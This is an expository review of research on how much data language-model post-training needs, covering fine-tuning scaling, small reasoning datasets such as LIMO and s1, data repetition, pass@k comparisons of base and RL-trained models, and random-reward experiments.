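Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises $k$ by 55%, but going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only 24%. Tan and colleagues call this saturation. The slowdown is visible in the data, but the limit, $K_{\max}$, is uncertain. Tan and colleagues assume in their formula that a limit exists, they tested nothing above 72 billion parameters, and $K_{\max}$ is 0.135 in another fit, to the early part of each training run.

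Part of the rise in $k$ comes from measuring progress by the share of errors removed, because the same gain in accuracy removes a larger share of a stronger model's errors.

Even if $k$ levelled off completely, larger models could still need less data to reach a given accuracy. As with supervised fine-tuning on maths, the slope of a learning curve is different from the horizontal distance between two curves. If the 32-billion-parameter model kept improving at its fitted rate, it would need more than four times as much data to match the 72-billion-parameter model's final accuracy. In practice, its accuracy might level off before then.

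$D$ also counts each repeated use of the same problem. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training problems fixed while repeating smaller sets more often. They found no clear loss of performance with up to 25 repetitions, but the model overfitted at 100. A developer could therefore collect far fewer distinct problems than $D$ suggests. Moderate repetition probably does little harm because the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem.

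The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But when the amount of compute was fixed, larger models were less consistently better. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because each training step used less compute and it could therefore train for more steps.

### Supervised fine-tuning in 2026

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published by the model-hosting company Baseten, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. They used 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets, which they called security, leasing, support and docs. A model had drafted and revised each response in the datasets until it passed an evaluation built with the customer.

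Larger models reached a lower loss on every dataset. The Qwen3 results fitted a power law with a floor, $L = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ from 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning. LoRA achieved about 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, so O'Neill and colleagues used it to test how model size interacts with data.

They trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, and these percentages were nearly the same at all three model sizes. A multiplicative law would produce this pattern if the irreducible loss were negligible. The pattern fits neither of the opposing claims about maths, that better models gain more from extra data or that they gain less.

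How much less data a larger model needs depends on how much extra data helps on the task. Suppose a larger model has a 5% lower loss than a smaller one after the same training. If the data trends follow power laws, the larger model could match the smaller one with 22% less data on leasing and about half the data on security. The reduction is larger on security because extra examples help less there, so a worse model needs more of them to catch up.

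The floor in the size law suggests that the data saved by using a larger model will eventually level off. On leasing, the LoRA fit implies that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 0.31 after 5,000 examples. If more data lowered that floor by the same fraction as it lowered the measured losses, some losses could be reached only with more examples, however large the model. But the fit is based on six models, and its 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.12 to 0.37. The test of extra data also covered too narrow a range of sizes, 4 to 14 billion parameters, to show whether extra data would still lower the loss by the same fraction in larger models.

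Repeating data worked much less well than it had in reinforcement learning. When the model saw the same total number of examples, making fewer passes through 10,000 examples instead of more passes through 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose, though scores on the customers' own evaluations did not drop.

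Size is also harder to define for many newer models because they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion per token. O'Neill and colleagues found that it fine-tuned about as well as an ordinary model with 8.5 billion parameters, which is close to the geometric mean of its two counts, 10 billion. The geometric mean was also the best of three ways to estimate equivalent size for models with 80 and 235 billion parameters. However, all three mixture-of-experts models had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the base models they were compared with, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

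### Model size or better pretraining

When a larger model needs less fine-tuning data, the reason may be its size, or that the company trained it on more or better text than its smaller models. Researchers who use released models can't separate these effects.

| Experiment | Model size | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, size runs | 1 to 16 billion | Same data for every size |
| Zhang and colleagues, pretraining runs | 1 billion only | 84 to 283 billion tokens |
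| Barnett | 2.8 billion only | 256 to 143,000 steps |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion | Released models, not controlled |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 0.6 to 235 billion | Released models, not controlled |
| Yuan and colleagues | 7 to 33 billion | Released models, two generations |

Tan and colleagues say parameter count is their only variable because the Qwen2.5 models share an architecture, but they had no control over how Alibaba pretrained them. Their Llama test also mixes two releases, with the two smaller models from Llama 3.2 and the two larger from Llama 3.1.

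Zhang and colleagues' runs with different model sizes are therefore the best evidence in the table that size itself reduces the data needed. Doubling the size of the 1-billion-parameter model cut the fine-tuning data needed by a factor of 11 for English–German translation, 5.4 for English–Chinese and 6.8 for summarisation. Doubling its pretraining tokens instead cut the data needed by factors of 2.6, 2.3 and 2.4. The pretraining figures are rougher, because the researchers used checkpoints from one long run instead of training a separate model to completion for each amount of data. They also warn that more varied pretraining data might matter more for creative writing than for translation.

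Yuan and colleagues came to a different conclusion from their work on grade-school maths. Among Meta's models, pretraining loss predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than the number of parameters did:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after adding many sampled solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.80 | 35.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.75 | 41.6% | 50.3% |
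| LLaMA-13B | 1.73 | 43.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.62 | 54.6% | |

Llama 2 was pretrained for longer than the first LLaMA. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost matched the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 came within five points of a model more than twice its size. Parameter count alone would not have predicted either result. Yuan and colleagues warn that companies measure pretraining loss on different text with different tokenizers, so the values aren't strictly comparable and the relationship between loss and performance shouldn't be used for regression.

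The last column complicates their conclusion. With only the original training problems and solutions, the two 7-billion-parameter models were 5.7 points apart, and the 13-billion-parameter models were 7.0 points apart. After training on a much larger pool of correct solutions sampled from several models, the gaps fell to 1.0 and 3.3 points. In these results, at least, extra fine-tuning data made up for much of the weaker pretraining. Yuan and colleagues suggest that with enough fine-tuning data, model size would become the better predictor.

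They also found that better models needed more fine-tuning data to beat their own performance with worked examples in the prompt. This is compatible with better models needing less data to reach a fixed score, because their prompted scores are higher. A company that already gets good results from prompting a large model could make it worse by fine-tuning it on a small dataset.

Pretraining loss can fail to predict how much fine-tuning data a very heavily pretrained model needs. Springer and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo-1B kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, while its performance after instruction tuning peaked earlier and then fell to about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. They didn't measure how much fine-tuning data each checkpoint needed, but if a later checkpoint does worse with the same data, its lower pretraining loss has not reduced the data it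 needs to match the earlier one.

They reproduced the problem in models of 15 to 90 million parameters, which they pretrained separately on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Extra pretraining helped overall until this growing sensitivity outweighed its benefit. Smaller learning rates delayed that point, although they can limit how much the model learns from the new data.

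Springer and colleagues found no decline in the 7-billion-parameter model they tested, which could mean that larger models are less prone to it or only that the test stopped too early. OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the larger model was trained on only about 430 per parameter. It would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, so if the ratio is what matters, some widely used models may be approaching the range where the problem appeared.

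## Whether a thousand examples are enough for reasoning

A thousand chat examples can make a base model sound like an assistant, but accuracy on grade-school maths kept rising as models were trained on thousands of worked solutions. But in early 2025, two research groups reported that about a thousand examples could train a model to solve competition problems. Their examples were reasoning traces, in which a stronger model works through a problem at length, checks its steps and sometimes starts again before it answers. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and much of the dispute is about how much that earlier training contributed to the results.

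### LIMO and s1

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended LIMA's argument to reasoning. They proposed that a few well-designed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in a subject that pretraining has covered thoroughly. On this hypothesis, the number of examples a model needs depends on how complete its knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the problems are.

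The first version, in February 2025, used 817 examples. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems. The revised version, released that July, used 800 examples and scored 63.3% and 95.6%. Ye and colleagues chose the 800 in four steps:

1. They started with tens of millions of maths problems and dropped any that a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved within four attempts.
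2. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, tried each remaining problem 32 times. They kept the 2,125 problems that it solved only one to three times.
3. They collected solutions from that model, from DeepSeek's full R1 and from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and gave each solution a quality score.
4. They took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 with the highest scores.

The quality score mostly measures style. Length counts for 30%, and the rest comes from how often certain words appear: "check" and "verify" (20%), "perhaps" and "might" (25%), and "therefore" and "since" (25%). The score still seems to identify better training data. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions, and found that models trained on higher-scoring solutions did better across all five levels of the score.

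They also fine-tuned the same starting model on two much larger datasets. NuminaMath contains conventional worked solutions, while OpenThoughts contains traces from R1 on maths, science, code and puzzles.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Elementary maths | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 16.5% | 79.4% | 56.7% | 48.0% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 36.2% | 25.8% |
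| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 76.2% | 70.7% |

The abstract compares LIMO's 63.3% with 6.5% for earlier fine-tuned models. That baseline is weak, because training on NuminaMath made the model worse. OpenThoughts is a stronger baseline, but its results look odd. The model trained on it gained 34 points on competition maths and lost 18 on elementary maths, which suggests that something other than its reasoning went wrong, such as failing to finish or format its answers.

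Ye and colleagues' AIME results show little sign of the early plateau they describe as data increased. Models trained on the top 400, 800 and 2,000 examples from the same quality ranking scored 57.5%, 63.3% and 69.6%. Each doubling of the data removed 13% to 14% of the remaining errors, both below 800 examples and above. The larger sets included lower-ranked examples, so the curve may understate what more data of equal quality would add. However, six points on AIME is only about two problems. Every model also made 15 passes through its data, so the larger sets came with more training. MATH500 can't show much of a trend, because the model already scored 94.8% with 400 examples.

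s1, the other small dataset, contains 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of about 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A model trained on it scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, one more problem out of 30, and training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave 36.7%, four fewer. Careful selection therefore raised the score more than adding the other 58,000 examples did. This is better evidence for the curation claim than LIMO's table, because the small set is part of the large one and the traces come from the same source.

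Some of s1's published score came from budget forcing, a technique that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how budget forcing cuts off the reasoning at a chosen length and makes the model answer. It can also extend the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" where the model would otherwise stop, which sometimes leads the model to identify a mistake. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50% to 57% without any more training data.

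### What the starting model had already seen

Ye and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by fine-tuning the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 800 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but scored only 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, particularly in maths and code.

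The difference in pretraining probably explains much of the gap between the two Qwen models. LIMO notes that Meta used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning in Llama 3, about twice the total it gives for Llama 2's training. But both Qwen models had also been post-trained, and their post-training may have differed too. Alibaba says it pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, then put the instruct models through supervised fine-tuning on over a million examples and several stages of reinforcement learning. LIMO used 800 examples, less than 0.1% as many as Alibaba used for supervised fine-tuning.

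The selection process also drew on other people's supervision. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B filtered LIMO's problems and wrote some of its solutions, and DeepSeek had made that model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples. Training on LIMO's small dataset takes little compute, but a group without access to a strong reasoning model couldn't have built the dataset. LIMO is also limited as evidence about frontier models, since somebody has to train the first teacher by other means.

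*Continually self-improving AI* treats s1's result as showing that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained weights. The result is equally consistent with the possibility that a million earlier examples taught the model to solve maths problems and the last thousand taught it to work for longer before answering. In both explanations, the last thousand examples taught the model little mathematics. But the superficial alignment hypothesis attributes this ability to pretraining, and an experiment that starts from an instruction-tuned model can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the supervision that followed it.

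Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports the point on which the two accounts agree. They had R1 write solutions to three sets of 500 problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set. Training on past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. The easy set must have given around 35%, roughly double the starting model's 16.5%. Solutions to easy problems can't have taught the model much competition maths. They probably taught it to try alternatives and check its work, and it could apply those habits to mathematics it already knew.

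Under Li and Liu's definition, whether this counts as elicitation depends on how often the starting model could have solved the same problems in a larger, fixed number of attempts. The model's 16.5% score is an average over four attempts per problem, which are too few to show whether it solves a problem rarely or never.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have included some of the test problems. Ye and colleagues checked that none of their training problems overlapped with their benchmarks, but they had no control over Alibaba's pretraining data, and AIME 2024 took place several months before Qwen2.5's release. The first version of LIMO scored 57.1% on that exam and, according to the project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), 44.6% on AIME 2025, which took place after the release. The drop could be due to prior exposure or to a harder set of 30 problems. The 2025 score is still high enough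 to rule out memorised answers as the main explanation for LIMO's success.

### Reading 400 examples 128 times

LIMO's training recipe uses 15 passes through the data, and s1's uses five. Developers usually make fewer passes through large datasets. Allen Institute researchers trained Olmo 3 on over two million examples for two passes, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 for two or three. Comparisons between small and large datasets have therefore often differed in the number of passes as well as in dataset size.

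Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the two. They trained three base models on random subsets of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, from 200 to 51,200 examples, keeping only complete reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens. The model's weights changed once per example, so the number of updates was the number of examples multiplied by the number of passes. Holding that product at 51,200 gave these average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

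| Examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For the same amount of training, Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high when trained repeatedly on 400 examples as when trained on 51,200. The other two models did best with several thousand examples, and the smallest model lost most of its gains when repetition became extreme. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, which should have favoured the largest dataset, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage of repetition.

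Much of the difference comes from whether the model finishes its answers. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers within a limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished answer scores zero, so the one-pass models couldn't score above 24%, however well they reasoned. Learning to stop and state an answer is close to learning format, in the sense of format used in the superficial alignment hypothesis. Surprisingly, one pass over 51,200 examples of complete answers didn't teach it.

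Improvement levelled off once a model had almost memorised its training examples, meaning that its top prediction matched nearly every token in them. By then its loss on held-out traces had risen substantially, which would normally be a reason to stop training much earlier. The LIMA study also found that chat responses improved while held-out loss rose. This may explain why O'Neill and colleagues seemed to find the opposite with business data, where more distinct examples beat more repetition. They compared validation loss, which, at least in reasoning, can rise while answers improve.

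Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may draw out abilities from pretraining instead of teaching new ones, though they say they have no definite explanation. They started from base models, so earlier instruction tuning can't account for the gains, as it might with LIMO and s1. Their test of incorrect solutions also supports elicitation. Using traces from Qwen3-8B, they trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on 400 with correct final answers and another on 400 with incorrect ones, for 16 passes each. The model trained on incorrect answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the one trained on correct answers, which was ahead by one point on AIME 2025. If the models had been learning mathematics from these solutions, the mistakes should have lowered the scores. However, the incorrect traces probably came from harder problems, which may have made them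 more useful in other ways.

Kopiczko and colleagues capped every run at 51,200 updates, so the largest dataset never got a second pass. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 400 examples are as good as 51,200 when a developer can train for longer. When they instead held the number of passes at 16, going from 400 to 1,600 examples written by Qwen3-8B raised Olmo3-7B's average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. The larger set got four times as much training, but extra training alone doesn't guarantee a gain. With examples written by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase raised the score only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

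So more data can still help if it comes from a good teacher and the model makes enough passes through it. When a thousand examples beat a hundred thousand, the only reason may be that training on the larger set stopped too soon.

### Against the large open datasets

The OpenThoughts project reported considerably better results for its data than those in LIMO's table. Its 32-billion-parameter model, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 114,000 examples, scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.6% on MATH500 in the project's tests. Ye and colleagues measured 50.2% and 80.6% for the same starting model and dataset. The gap between the two AIME scores is larger than LIMO's lead on that test, so training and testing conditions could account for the lead.

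Going by each group's figures for its own model, LIMO scores slightly below OpenThoughts on AIME 2024 and above it on MATH500, which is remarkable for a dataset with fewer than 1% as many examples. But all the OpenThoughts traces came from one teacher model, R1, whereas LIMO could also draw on QwQ-32B, which came out later.

DeepSeek's dataset of 800,000 examples led to a higher score than LIMO's 800 on AIME 2024, the harder test. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model trained on DeepSeek's dataset, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 94.3% on MATH500 in DeepSeek's tests. It started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, so it had none of the instruction tuning that LIMO relied on. LIMO trails it by nine points on AIME, or about three problems, and matches it on MATH500, where both are near the top of the scale. With 2,000 examples, LIMO's gap on AIME narrows to three points.

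The small sets compare well with the first open reasoning datasets and easily beat older collections of conventional solutions, but they do worse than the best large sets on difficult problems. This is roughly what one would expect if the first thousand traces mostly teach a way of working. One group of researchers sorted the AIME 2024 problems by how often models solved them. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 random traces raised its accuracy on the medium problems from about 10% to about 90%. On the hard problems, with datasets of up to 20,000 examples, accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of examples and levelled off at about 65%. The fine-tuned models solved none of the hardest problems.

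On a benchmark of mostly medium problems, a thousand examples would produce nearly all of the improvement, while on one of hard problems, accuracy would keep rising slowly as examples were added. MATH500 and AIME differ in this way, which is why LIMO's results seem to plateau on MATH500 but not on AIME.

The OpenThoughts project later built a much larger dataset, OpenThoughts3, released in June 2025 with 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B. Scores were still improving as the dataset approached that size. It contains far fewer distinct problems, since the project found it useful to collect up to 16 answers to the same question. Extra answers had also helped in Yuan and colleagues' work on grade-school maths, and they may give a model some of the benefits of repetition without showing it identical text.

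Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 53% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts3, while the first version of LIMO, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 44.6%. The larger dataset also had a newer teacher, so its size can't explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that 800 examples had already brought out most of what the 32-billion-parameter model could do.

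Small datasets also work far less well with small models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 traces from R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance available to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the larger model, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, also produced substantial gains, so its advantage did not come only from having more weights to adjust.

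LIMO's results have the same pattern. After fine-tuning on its 800 examples, Qwen2.5 models scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 with 3 billion parameters, 63.3% with 32 billion and 68.3% with 72 billion. When other researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on the LIMO and s1 datasets, the models scored 65.0% and 55.8% on MATH500, about 30 to 40 points below 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The OpenThoughts3 result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to solve competition problems, but this took over a thousand times as many examples as LIMO used.

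## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks

A model fine-tuned on reasoning traces can copy methods from the stronger model that wrote them. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model learns only from its own scored attempts. Its accuracy can still double, and this is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that post-training only selects among abilities the base model already has. But training can't reinforce a correct answer until the model has produced one, so sceptics suspect that the model could already solve the problems and has only become more reliable.

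### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers test this suspicion with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
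| 2% | 28% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60% per attempt. The chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts rises by 58 points at $k=1$ but by less than one point at $k=256$. A large improvement on an ordinary benchmark may therefore come entirely from problems the base model could already solve.

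Training can even lower pass@k when $k$ is large. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and after training solve one in 90% of attempts and the other in none. Its average pass@1 would rise from 2% to 45%, while its average pass@256 would fall from 99% to 50%.

In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

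$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For maths, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt on all six maths benchmarks, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved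 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
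| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model had lost the ability to solve about 43 of the 821 Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts. However, the early results are closer to a tie. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH at $k=256$, and all six beat it on MATH500. The later decline may partly reflect the small training set, since 450 steps of 128 problems amount to about 29 passes through it.

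Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their direct evidence for this is limited to only two AIME problems, with 16 responses to each. On these, the base model gave the trained model's responses probabilities typical of its own more likely responses.

Pass@k can detect when training adds abilities the base model lacks. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$. This fits Li and Liu's point that a stronger teacher can supply behaviour the student lacked.

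### Lucky guesses, longer training and combined skills

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, so a base model might score well given many attempts without sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter model could sometimes guess without working them out. On the 18 that were left, the base model still overtook the trained one. They also read the models' correct responses to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems, and the trained model to four.

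Those numbers are small, and Wen and colleagues later disputed the conclusion. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wen's group introduced a stricter measure, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and concluded that reinforcement learning does expand reasoning ability.

Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on programming problems. Among about 50 problems in one range, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. But their starting models for code had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison what a base model could do.

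Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) trained for much longer, and NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* credits it with expanding the range of problems a model could solve, although progress stalled or reversed after thousands of steps. The reported expansion conflicts with the falling scores in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, so duration alone probably doesn't decide the outcome. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 improved pass@k at large $k$, but the base model still scored higher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum.

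Reinforcement learning might also create an ability by combining skills that the model already has. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete all 20 in 36% of attempts.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) describes an experiment with invented operations on strings of letters. Models that already knew the individual operations were trained with reinforcement learning to combine them, and could then handle longer combinations than they had seen in that training. Because the operations were invented, pretraining couldn't have supplied worked examples of the combinations. The experiment shows that models can learn to combine skills this way, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement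 on ordinary maths benchmarks comes from doing so.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in maths, on one problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching its score after training on 1,209 problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model little new mathematics, since teaching it much should require many problems.

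One of the problems that worked well was to calculate the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The model could already solve it before training, answering 12.7, the correct value to one decimal place, in 58% of 128 attempts. Training still worked even though it used an incorrect answer of 12.8 from the answer key.

Much of the improvement came from formatting. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses put an answer in the box that the grading program reads. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem and rewarded any answer the program could read, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded the answer in the key. Formatting alone could account for about 80% of the gain. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, without training, gave 59.0%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same prompt gave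 75.4%, 3.8 points below the score from training.

This is good evidence of elicitation, but "one example" makes the training sound smaller than it was. The model learned from more than a million attempts at the problem, with 1,024 in each of well over a thousand steps. The effect was much weaker on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with the full set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single maths problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology. A maths problem can't have taught the model biology, so it must have changed how the model used what it already knew.

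Bauer and colleagues studied a less extreme case. They trained Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, on 100 to 500 problems that a program had generated. Some training sets contained only easy problems, while others mixed easy, medium and hard ones. These are the accuracies on mixed test sets:

| Task and training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
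| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

For counting, a hundred mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones, which is why Bauer and colleagues claim up to five times better sample efficiency. The advantage didn't appear on graph problems, where the model often ran out of space before it could answer. They ran each setting only once, and the counting and spatial tests had 200 problems each, so differences of a few points mean little. They also fixed the number of training steps, so the model made fewer passes over larger datasets, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' work on reasoning traces. Training on a hundred problems can double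 a model's accuracy on the spatial test, but without pass@k scores we can't tell whether the model could occasionally solve those problems before training.

### Random rewards and the trouble with Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Even rewarding incorrect answers added 24.6 points, according to the paper's original abstract, as quoted by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu.

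Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. GRPO, the algorithm used here, compares several attempts at the same problem, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. With random rewards, these changes should roughly cancel out. Shao and colleagues think clipping prevents this. Clipping limits how far each round of updates can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Training then tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

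Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as Python code without running it, and these solutions tend to be more accurate than its others. Training with random rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models don't have the same useful tendency for training to strengthen, and random rewards often failed to improve them.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that this training makes the model retrieve memorized answers. The other explanation is that the effect depends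 on how strong the model is. In support of this, some researchers have found the effect outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping bias is too small to explain it. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the cause remains unsettled.

The stage of pretraining matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied accurate and random rewards to successive checkpoints. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with accurate rewards, and some from the middle stage of training reached high accuracy even with random rewards. This suggests that pretraining must supply the basic skills before reinforcement learning can help much, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning can build on those skills.

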